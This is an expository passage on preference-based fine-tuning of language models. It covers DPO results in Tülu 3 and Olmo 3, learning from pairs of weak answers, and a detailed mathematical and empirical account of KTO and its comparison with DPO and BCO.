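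The benefit of DPO is easiest to measure when developers also release the SFT checkpoint. Geng and colleagues tested Tülu 3 8B on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and chat. Its average score rose from 57.2 after SFT to 63.0 after DPO. OLMo 2 7B, whose preference data came from nearly the same procedure, rose from 50.0 to 54.8. For that model, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a sweep of learning rates from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $1\times10^{-6}$, of which the highest was chosen.

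### Learning from pairs of weak answers

The Tülu 3 recipe assumes access to models much stronger than the one being trained. Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that this isn't necessary, because a model can learn from the difference in quality (the "delta") between two answers. Even if the chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes, so that imitating it would not help, the model can improve by learning to prefer it to a worse one.

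The first test of the idea used a trait that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs in which a three-heading answer beat a two-heading answer raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the number to 1.1, and using pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed the original average. The results support the hypothesis and also show that DPO can push a trait far beyond the level in its training examples.

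The main experiment kept the 271,000 Tülu 3 prompts and the Tülu 3 8B model after SFT, but replaced the answers. One small model wrote every chosen response and an even smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one, with no judge evaluating them.

| Source of the preference pairs | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average score of Tülu 3 8B after DPO |
|---|---|---|
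| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several stronger models | 63.0 |

Tülu 3 8B scored 57.2 before DPO, so all four datasets helped. The best of the cheap ones matched the original, since the 0.4-point difference between them is too small to matter. That dataset was labeled on the assumption that the larger model's answer was better. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel it, GPT-4o picked the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time, and training on the new labels gave a score of 62.9.

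One of the small models was better than Tülu 3 8B at competition math, though. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Tülu 3 8B scored 31.2 before DPO. Tülu's rise to 42.6 may therefore come from learning from better answers. GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, is a better test because the small model was weaker there. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2 and Tülu 3 8B scored 76.0, yet training on the smaller model's answers raised Tülu's score to 79.8.

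To find out how large the difference in quality has to be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated samples of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores after DPO rose with the average gap in ratings up to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The original Tülu 3 data and the best cheap dataset both have larger gaps than that, which would explain why they performed alike.

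A positive gap did not always improve the model. DPO made Tülu 3 8B worse when the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, and the likelihood of both chosen and rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that both answers were so much better than the model's own that pushing down the rejected ones suppressed good behavior. Pairs with chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model helped less than expected from their gap, probably because that model was so much weaker than Tülu 3 8B.

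They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input. A student classifier learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a less accurate teacher. If both teachers' weights are scaled to unit length, subtracting the worse teacher's from the better one's gives a direction that points partly towards the correct weights, however poor both teachers are. With many inputs, the teachers' errors are usually almost unrelated to the student's, so they don't reinforce its mistakes. The student can then improve if training stops before it picks up too many of the teachers' errors. A language model trained with DPO is much more complicated, so the proof mostly shows that the effect is possible.

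### DPO before reinforcement learning

Ettinger and colleagues built the pairs for Olmo 3 Think on this principle, using Qwen3 32B to generate the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B to generate the rejected ones. An early 7-billion-parameter version averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. More SFT on the chosen answers lowered this to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The chosen answers weren't weak, since Qwen3 32B itself scored 83.2. The result therefore supports a narrower point, that a model can still learn from the contrast between two answers when imitating the better one no longer helps.

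Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards follows DPO. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or code with tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. These tasks need no preference labels. Olmo 3 also includes some chat prompts, for which a language model scores the responses. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, SFT alone averaged 70.1, SFT with DPO 72.7, and SFT with reinforcement learning 71.9, while all three stages together did best, at 74.1. These are single runs, so the order of the middle two could change.

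The scores of the 32-billion-parameter models after each training stage show that the stages improve different skills. The reinforcement-learning columns give scores for the final Olmo 3.1 versions. AIME is a mathematics competition, and IFBench checks whether answers obey precise instructions.

| Benchmark | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
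| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 |

DPO brought the largest gains in chat quality, but reinforcement learning then reversed some of them. In the Think model, it reversed all of them, while scores on mathematics and following precise instructions kept rising. DPO also considerably improved the mathematics score of the Instruct model, which had started much lower.

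Other open developers have kept a preference stage, and Lambert lists three from 2025. Hugging Face applied DPO to reasoning traces after SFT for SmolLM3. Liquid AI used length-normalized DPO before a final round of reinforcement learning for LFM2. Nvidia combined DPO with a loss for classifying single answers as good or bad for Nemotron 3. In 2026, *WildTrace* used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, the same order as Olmo 3.

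Lambert thinks DPO produces a good model but not the best one. He thinks it suits recipes like Olmo's, which draw training data from many teacher models, and that most laboratories have the engineering staff to use methods that can produce better models. He worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, so he knows these recipes firsthand, but his account of the leading laboratories is partly conjecture because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full training recipes of their flagship models. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of them use DPO.

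## How does KTO learn from answers marked only good or bad?

The DPO recipes above all need at least two answers to the same prompt. A chatbot usually shows its user one answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so the feedback it collects usually contains no pairs. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues proposed in *KTO* (2024), trains on these ratings of individual answers. It keeps DPO's frozen reference model and log-ratios, but compares each answer with a shared reference point instead of a rejected answer.

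### The data

Each training example has a prompt, an answer and a label of good or bad. The label can come from any test with two outcomes. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, builds on the KTO loss for computer code. In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied KTO to reasoning on factual questions. They had Qwen3 8B answer each question once with its reasoning switched on and once with it off. If the model was right only with reasoning, they marked the reasoning good, and if it was right only without, they marked it bad. After filtering, they had 4,830 good examples and 2,143 bad ones.

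Developers can also split preference pairs into single answers. The documentation for Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, a public implementation, describes an automatic conversion that marks every chosen answer good and every rejected answer bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the same conversion and called it naive. A rejected answer may be good, just not as good as the chosen one. Converting numerical ratings to good or bad requires a cut-off, which is also somewhat arbitrary. For example, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) counted a helpfulness score of 5 as good and everything below it as bad in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*.

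In real feedback, the good and bad answers can also come from different kinds of prompts, a problem that pairs avoid. Jung and colleagues imagine a deployed model that writes well but codes badly. Its good answers would come mostly from writing prompts and its bad ones from coding prompts, so the labels would partly reflect the subject. Standard KTO does not correct for this. Jung and colleagues do so with a small classifier that estimates, from the prompt alone, the odds that the prompt belongs to the thumbs-up set. They multiply the loss on each bad answer by those odds, which gives a bad piece of writing more influence than a bad piece of code.

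### What KTO takes from prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people choose between gambles. Its value function converts an outcome $z$, such as a sum of money, into the value a person attaches to it:

$$v(z)=g^{\alpha}\ \text{ for a gain},\qquad v(z)=-\lambda\,|g|^{\alpha}\ \text{ for a loss},\qquad g=z-z_0$$

Here $g$ is the gain, or the loss if negative, relative to a reference point $z_0$, which is often what the person already has. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the median person had an $\alpha$ of 0.88 and a $\lambda$ of 2.25. With these numbers, a gain of \$100 has a value of 57.5 and a gain of \$200 has a value of 105.9. Doubling the gain less than doubles its value, which is called diminishing sensitivity. A loss of \$100 has a value of −129.5, so this person also shows loss aversion, feeling the loss more than twice as strongly as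 an equal gain.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives the example of a gamble that wins \$100 with 80% probability and loses \$100 with 20%. Its expected value is \$60, but most people would give it up for far less. Under the median value function, it is worth about as much as a guaranteed \$30.

The full theory also has a weighting function to account for people overestimating the chance of rare events. Ethayarajh and colleagues left this out of KTO on the grounds that people never see a language model's full distribution of answers. The later *Humanline* variants of DPO and KTO include a version of the weighting function.

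### The loss

In KTO, the log-ratio $h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)$ takes the place of money. A good answer should have a log-ratio above $z_0$ and a bad answer one below it. The loss on a single example is

$$\ell_{\text{KTO}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

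and training minimizes its average over the dataset. $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights of good and bad answers (D and U stand for desirable and undesirable).

The logistic function $\sigma$ replaces the power function because, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the exponent made training numerically unstable. One difficulty is that the power function's slope is infinite at the reference point, where every answer starts. The logistic function has a finite slope there and flattens on both sides, so it keeps the diminishing sensitivity. Unlike the power function, it eventually levels off completely.

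KTO changes loss aversion more. In prospect theory, $\lambda$ multiplies every outcome below the reference point. KTO's weights instead depend on whether the answer is labeled good or bad, so a good answer has the weight $\lambda_D$ even when its log-ratio is below $z_0$. Both weights are 1 by default, so KTO has no loss aversion unless the developer adds it.

$\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off. In practice, it limits how far the policy moves, much as it does in DPO. DPO's $\beta$ comes from RLHF's KL penalty, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues added it to KTO directly. They did not derive the KTO loss from the RLHF objective, so DPO's guarantee of reaching the same optimum as RLHF under ideal conditions does not apply to KTO.

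### The reference point

Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against everything else the model might have written. They therefore set $z_0$ to the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers.

This choice also cancels the partition function $Z(x)$, which DPO cancels by comparing paired answers. Under RLHF's optimal policy, an answer's implicit reward is its true reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$. Averaging over the policy's answers shows that $\beta z_0$ is the average true reward minus the same term. KTO subtracts $\beta z_0$ from the implicit reward, which leaves the answer's true reward minus the average for that prompt. In the three-answer example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy's average reward is 1.06, so answers A, B and C score −1.06, −0.06 and 0.94 without being compared directly.

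The cancellation requires a separate $z_0$ for each prompt, computed from fresh samples. Sampling is slow, so KTO uses a rough substitute that needs only the answers already in the batch. It pairs each prompt with the next example's answer, and the last prompt with the first answer. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero:

$$\hat z_0=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}h_{\pi_\theta}(x_i,\,y_{i+1})\Big),\qquad y_{m+1}=y_1$$

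Suppose the mismatched log-ratios in a batch of four examples are −1, 3, 4 and 2. Their average is 2, so $z_0$ is 2 for all four examples. If the average were −1.5, $z_0$ would be 0.

Ethayarajh and colleagues use mismatched answers, even though an answer about tax law is a strange continuation of a question about cooking. They avoid the matched answers because people often picked those as clearly good or clearly bad, which gives them unusually large log-ratios. Calculating the mismatched log-ratios takes extra computation, but the training program doesn't have to compute gradients for them.

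The estimate is biased because a true KL divergence averages over answers that the policy would write to the prompt, and the mismatched answers are very different from those. Training may also lower the probability of a bad answer after any prompt, which would make the estimate too low. Replacing negative averages with zero raises the estimate but reduces noise. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that people's reference points are biased too, because recent examples come to mind more easily. This is a reason to tolerate some bias, but it doesn't show that the estimate is biased in the same way. Because the whole batch shares one value, the partition functions also no longer cancel exactly.

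To stabilize training, Ethayarajh and colleagues treat $z_0$ as a constant during each update, so no gradient passes through it. If gradients did pass through it, they would partly train the model to answer the wrong question, because the loss on a bad answer falls when $z_0$ rises, and $z_0$ rises when mismatched answers become more likely.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* describes $z_0$ as a check on crude improvements. If training raises a good answer's log-ratio from 5 to 8 but also raises $z_0$ from 2 to 5, the loss doesn't change, so the policy has to learn what is specific to good answers. But KTO doesn't backpropagate through $z_0$, its estimate of the KL divergence, so no term in the update directly reduces that divergence. As in DPO, the policy changes more slowly only because the examples' weights shrink.

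Other implementations estimate the reference point differently. Wang and colleagues use a moving average over training instead of a separate value for each batch. Jung and colleagues' method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), uses the midpoint between the average implicit rewards of good and bad answers, also with a moving average. Developers can also fix $z_0$ at zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this reasonable if SFT has already trained the model on the same good answers, because the estimate then quickly approaches zero. Without that SFT stage, they say the estimate is necessary.

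### The gradient

As in DPO, every log-ratio starts at 0, and so does $z_0$. With both weights at 1, every example therefore starts with a loss of 0.5.

At a later step with $\beta$ at 0.1 and $z_0$ at 2, a good answer with a log-ratio of 5 is 3 above the reference point. Its value is $\sigma(0.3)=0.574$ and its loss is 0.426. A bad answer with a log-ratio of −10 is 12 below the reference point, so its value is $\sigma(1.2)=0.769$ and its loss is 0.231. The bad answer has the lower loss because training has moved it further in the right direction.

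Write $u$ for $\beta\,(h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)-z_0)$. The gradient for a good answer is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{KTO}}=-\beta\,\lambda_D\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The gradient for a bad answer has the opposite sign and $\lambda_U$ in place of $\lambda_D$. Gradient descent therefore raises the probability of good answers and lowers that of bad ones. The factor $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$ serves the same purpose as DPO's pair weight. It peaks at 0.25 when the log-ratio equals $z_0$ and falls towards zero on both sides. In the example, it is 0.244 for the good answer and 0.178 for the bad one.

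DPO's weight is $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, and it approaches zero only when $m$ is large and positive. The table compares a good answer in KTO with a preference pair in DPO, with $u = m$ in each row.

| $u$ or $m$ | KTO loss | KTO weight | DPO loss | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.993 |
| −1.5 | 0.818 | 0.149 | 1.701 | 0.818 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
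| 1.5 | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.201 | 0.182 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Both methods give little weight to examples that the policy already gets right. They differ most in the first row, where DPO gives nearly full weight to a badly misordered pair and KTO gives almost none to a good answer that has become very unlikely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $u=-5$ means a log-ratio 50 below $z_0$. If $z_0$ is zero, a 200-token answer reaches that value when each token is about 22% less likely than under the reference model.

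This could help with noisy labels. If someone clicked thumbs up on a useless answer by mistake, other examples will tend to push its probability down, and KTO will eventually stop pushing it back up. The same mechanism can also make KTO ignore a correct label on an answer that is hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a smaller $\beta$ and more epochs to reduce it. Difficulty here depends on how far training has moved an answer's probability, not on how unlikely the answer was originally. A good answer to which the reference model gives an extremely low probability still starts with a log-ratio of zero and the largest possible weight.

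KTO also differs from DPO when raters disagree, because a KTO-trained policy follows the majority without reflecting how large it was. Suppose many people rate the same answer and 73% of them mark it good. With equal weights and a fixed $z_0$, the average loss is $0.73-0.46\,\sigma(u)$, which keeps falling as $u$ grows. KTO therefore pushes the answer up without limit, as it would if everyone had marked it good, but about half as strongly. DPO's loss, by contrast, is lowest at a finite margin, which is about 1 when 73% of people prefer the same answer in a pair.

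BCO changes this part of the loss. It uses $-\log\sigma(u)$ for good answers and $-\log\sigma(-u)$ for bad ones, the standard loss for training a classifier. With 73% approval, this loss is lowest when $u$ is about 1. An answer far on the wrong side keeps nearly full weight, even if its label is wrong. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) prefers BCO to KTO for a similar reason, saying that BCO keeps gradients informative across samples.

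Jung and colleagues also prove that BCO's combined loss on a good and a bad answer to the same prompt is always greater than the DPO loss on that pair. Reducing the BCO loss therefore lowers the upper limit on the DPO loss, even if no training step compares the two answers. With implicit rewards of 0.5 and −1.0 and a reference point of zero, the BCO loss is 0.474 + 0.313 = 0.787, and the DPO loss is 0.201. KTO's loss doesn't limit the DPO loss in this way, because it can't exceed 2 for the two answers at the default weights, while the DPO loss can grow indefinitely as the bad answer's implicit reward rises above the good answer's.

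### Weights for unbalanced data

People who give feedback rarely produce equal numbers of good and bad labels. With 100 good answers, 1,000 bad ones and equal weights, the bad answers would dominate training. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac{3}{2}$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad answers. For a 1:10 ratio of good to bad, this means setting $\lambda_U$ to 1 and $\lambda_D$ to between 10 and 15. For the data of Wang and colleagues, in which good examples outnumber bad ones by 2.25 to 1, it would mean leaving $\lambda_D$ at 1 and setting $\lambda_U$ to between about 1.5 and 2.25. A large weight also magnifies mistakes, since one wrong thumbs-up then counts as much as 10 or 15 thumbs-down.

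The range comes from experiments rather than theory. A ratio of 4:3 worked best on a mixture of three human-feedback datasets, while 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. Any ratio above 1 gives good answers more total weight than bad ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this suits most benchmarks because those benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. They suggest a ratio below 1 may work better for a task such as preventing toxic output.

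If all the answers are good and $\beta$ is small, KTO is close to SFT, because all the weights stay near 0.25 and each step just raises the log-probability of the good answers. Hugging Face reports that some users have trained successfully on only good or only bad answers, and advises a conservative learning rate when all the answers are bad.

### Other settings

| Setting | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Hugging Face |
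|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | start at $5\times10^{-6}$ | $1\times10^{-6}$ by default |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 by default | 0.1 by default |
| Examples per update | 8 to 128 | 16 to 128 |
| Examples used for each $z_0$ estimate | at least 2 | at least 4 |
| Weighted ratio of good to bad | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.33 |

The recommendations differ most on the learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs 2 to 10 times DPO's rate, and chose $5\times10^{-6}$ for 8-billion-parameter models. Hugging Face allows a range of $5\times10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$, but warns that most models do worse above $1\times10^{-6}$ when $\beta$ is 0.1. Both recommendations are worth trying on a new project. If the rate is too high, the implicit rewards of good and bad answers both fall, when ideally only the rewards of bad answers would.

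For $\beta$, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest 0.01 to 0.1 if the model has already had SFT on the same data, and 0.1 to 0.5 if the reference model is already strong. Their best value was 0.05 for Llama 3 8B after SFT and 0.25 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The batch size also needs care because developers often combine several small batches into one large update, and each small batch has its own $z_0$. An update over 64 examples therefore has a poor reference point if the program processes them two at a time.

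### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a wider class that they call human-aware losses, or HALOs. A loss belongs to the class if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[a\;v\big(r_\theta(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big]+C$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the log-ratio times a scaling factor, $Q$ is a distribution over answers that sets the reference point, and $v$ is a value function that never decreases. The coefficient $a$ can differ between examples but can't be zero, and $C$ depends only on the data. For KTO, $Q$ is the policy itself and $v$ is logistic.

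DPO fits the definition if $v$ is $\log\sigma$ and $Q$ puts all its probability on the rejected answer. The reference point is then the rejected answer's implicit reward, and the difference inside $v$ is the margin. In this sense, DPO scores the chosen answer as a gain or loss relative to the rejected one.

DPO's value function has a form of loss aversion. Raising the margin from 0 to 1.5 lowers the loss by 0.49, while lowering it from 0 to −1.5 raises the loss by 1.01, about twice as much. KTO's loss changes by 0.32 in either direction. By default, DPO is therefore more loss-averse than KTO, though it lacks diminishing sensitivity to losses.

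PPO's objective is also a human-aware loss, but the ordinary SFT loss is not. If the policy and the reference model are the same, all log-ratios are zero, so a human-aware loss has the same value for every model, whereas the SFT loss varies from model to model.

The definition of a human-aware loss requires neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity, so meeting it is weak evidence that a loss resembles human judgment. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the name by analogy with "hardware-aware" algorithms, and they concede that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text.

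The KTO paper tested whether being a human-aware loss improves results, using seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. Two human-aware losses, DPO and an offline version of PPO, did at least as well at every size as two losses outside the class. The difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Four methods are too few to attribute the difference to the class itself, since they also differ in many other ways.

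The offline PPO result influenced KTO more directly. Offline PPO used no reward model and gave every chosen answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1, yet it matched DPO on every model except the largest, Llama 30B. This suggested that good-or-bad labels might be enough if the loss function had the right shape.

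## When does KTO do better than DPO, and when worse?

Offline PPO, with rewards of +1 and −1, had performed about as well as DPO on every model except the largest. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran the same test on KTO. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion on a combination of three human-feedback datasets (Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP). GPT-4 compared each model's answers with answers marked as preferred in the datasets, many of them written by people.

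After SFT, KTO and DPO did about equally well at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference. Part of the Llama gap is probably because models trained with DPO tend to ramble without SFT. On the two larger Llama models, KTO alone did about as well as SFT followed by KTO. Later runs on Llama 3 8B were also close, with KTO alone scoring 57.9 on the GSM8K word problems and SFT plus KTO 60.2.

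### Zephyr on UltraFeedback

Ethayarajh and colleagues got the KTO paper's best-known result by training the SFT version of Zephyr on UltraFeedback for one epoch. In one KTO run, they used only one answer from each pair, which halved the data.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
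| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| TyDiQA (questions in several languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| Average | 35.9 | 36.1 | 39.9 | 39.7 |

KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K and 8.5 on BBH, but by less than a point on MMLU and HumanEval, and it lost by 5.3 on TyDiQA. Leaving out GSM8K cuts its average lead from 3.8 points to 1.8. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of only 200 questions. Each score would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 13.5-point lead is probably real, but differences of 3 or 4 points on this benchmark could easily be chance.

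DPO looks weak here, raising the average by only 0.2 points. In the Tülu 3 recipe it added almost 6, though on a different model and different benchmarks. To compare like with like, Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate and optimizer (RMSProp) for every method, but identical settings can suit one loss better than another. They found elsewhere that KTO works best at 2 to 10 times DPO's learning rate, so this choice may have held KTO back. We also don't know what DPO would have scored with a learning rate chosen for this model and dataset. Later trials that tune each loss separately are a better guide to the size of the gap.

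### Does KTO need data that started as pairs?

Splitting a preference dataset into single answers could give KTO an advantage, because the data still contains a better answer to the same prompt for every bad one. To test this, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama 7B after removing up to 90% of the good answers and none of the bad ones. When they removed 90%, they set the weight of good answers to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still did at least as well as DPO trained on the full pairs, even though most of the bad answers no longer had a better answer to the same prompt in the data.

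A second check used Mistral 7B and OpenAssistant, a dataset where the answers to a prompt were written independently of each other. Keeping one answer per prompt removed 72% of the data. As judged by GPT-4, the model trained with KTO on the remaining data beat the dataset's preferred answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±3.6 points, so these figures don't establish a ranking, but they do support the claim that KTO can work without paired answers.

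The gap was wider with human judges. Paid annotators compared each model's answers to 214 OpenAssistant prompts with the answers in the dataset. They preferred the KTO model's answer 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%. That difference is significant at the 5% level, but it comes from one model and one dataset.

### What the ablations point to

Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed parts of the KTO loss and repeated the Zephyr run.

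| Version | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 39.9 |
| Reference point $z_0$ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 38.1 |
| Value function $\log\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 36.4 |
| Linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 29.7 |
| No reference model, $\lambda_D=1.75$ | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| DPO, for comparison | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 36.1 |

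Removing the reference point hurts performance relatively little, but the shape of the value function matters much more. With $\log\sigma$, which DPO also uses, KTO scores within 2.5 points of DPO on all three benchmarks in the table. Most of its lead on GSM8K disappears, as do its entire lead on BBH and its deficit on TyDiQA. Both versions of KTO train on single answers, so the advantage over DPO in this experiment seems to come from KTO's loss levelling off for answers on the wrong side of the reference point. With a linear value function, the loss never levels off and the BBH score collapses. Every example then affects the model with constant strength, as in the unlikelihood training that produced gibberish in the DPO paper.

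Experiments with image generation provide some independent support for KTO. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted KTO to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They tried a concave value function like DPO's, a convex one and KTO's logistic one, and the logistic one worked best. They trained on 237,530 images that someone had preferred at least once and 690,538 that nobody had. Their model scored higher than a released DPO-trained version in 51.6% to 78.4% of automatic comparisons, so the size of its advantage depended heavily on which scorer was used.

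The ablations give less support to loss aversion, the part of prospect theory that popular accounts tend to stress. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, explains KTO by the idea that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up. Halving the weight of good answers has this effect, and it lowered Zephyr's BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5 and its GSM8K score from 53.5 to 47.0. Doubling the weight instead lowered them to 45.3 and 43.0. Equal weights worked best on this balanced dataset.

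### Wrong labels and hard examples

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute KTO's results mainly to how it handles noisy data. They argue that KTO benefits from giving little weight to answers far on the wrong side of the reference point, since some of these may be mislabeled.

KTO's protection against wrong labels is weaker than this suggests. KTO gives the same weight, 0.149, to a correctly labeled example at $u=1.5$ and a mislabeled one at $u=-1.5$. DPO gives weights of 0.182 and 0.818 to pairs with the same margins, so the mislabeled pair gets 4.5 times the weight of the correct one. KTO avoids this amplification, but it discounts a wrong label only when the answer is further from the reference point than the correctly labeled answers are. At the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero, KTO weights right and wrong labels equally.

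KTO can also underfit by ignoring correct labels that are hard to learn, so Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better on preference data with little noise and few contradictions. They expect KTO to do better when the data has a lot of both, which they think is true of most public datasets.

*SeaPO* (2025) partially tests the noise argument. In some of its original data, the rejected answer was chosen at random from several candidates, so both answers in a pair could be correct. On the original data, DPO's results fluctuated slightly, while KTO improved the model modestly. Training on pairs with deliberately injected errors, which make the contrast clearer, raised DPO's average by almost 4 points. This fits that argument, but KTO still outperformed DPO on these cleaner pairs.

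The same protection is possible with pairs. *FocalPO* (2025) modifies DPO to put less weight on pairs that the model ranks incorrectly and more on those it already ranks correctly. A developer worried about mislabeled pairs can therefore keep the pairs and change the loss.

### Does DPO favor the minority?

The KTO paper has a second theoretical argument, Theorem 4.3, about raters who disagree. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and a share $p$ of the raters, more than half, prefers $y_a$ to $y_b$. The dataset contains both verdicts in these proportions. DPO's loss is then lowest when the margin equals the log-odds $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. The margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios, so dividing by $\beta$ and taking exponentials gives

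$$\frac{\pi^*(y_a\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_b\mid x)}=\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}$$

If the reference model favors $y_b$ strongly enough, the right-hand side is below 1 and the best DPO policy still produces the minority's answer more often. With 60% agreement and $\beta = 0.1$, the first factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so the reference model must make the minority's answer more than about 58 times as likely as the majority's. If these are the only two answers, the minority's must have more than 98% of the probability. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ratio only has to exceed 2.25.

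A 58-fold preference is extreme between short answers such as "yes" and "no", but ordinary between two particular long responses. It corresponds to a gap of only 4.05 in log-probability, and a few extra sentences can produce a larger one. With long responses, however, it matters less which of the two exact strings is more likely, because the policy can express the same view in many other ways.

RLHF has the same property. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 60% agreement means that the true rewards differ by $\log 1.5$. The KL-penalized optimum multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by the partition function, which cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities. This gives the equation above, with the same threshold of 58. The theorem thus describes the trade-off that the KL penalty is meant to make, and DPO reproduces it.

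The half of the theorem about KTO is also weaker than it looks. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, a KTO update raises the probability of the majority answer relative to the minority one. But they compare the direction of that update with where DPO ends up after training. DPO's first update goes in the same direction, because the margin starts at zero and its target is positive. DPO stops at that target, while KTO keeps raising the relative probability of the majority answer, even if only 51% of raters preferred it.

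Siding with the majority is desirable if the minority made mistakes. If the raters simply have different tastes or values, it erases a real disagreement, and Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that favoring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. The theorem probably explains little about the experiments, because it requires opposite verdicts on the same pair and preference datasets usually contain only one verdict per pair.

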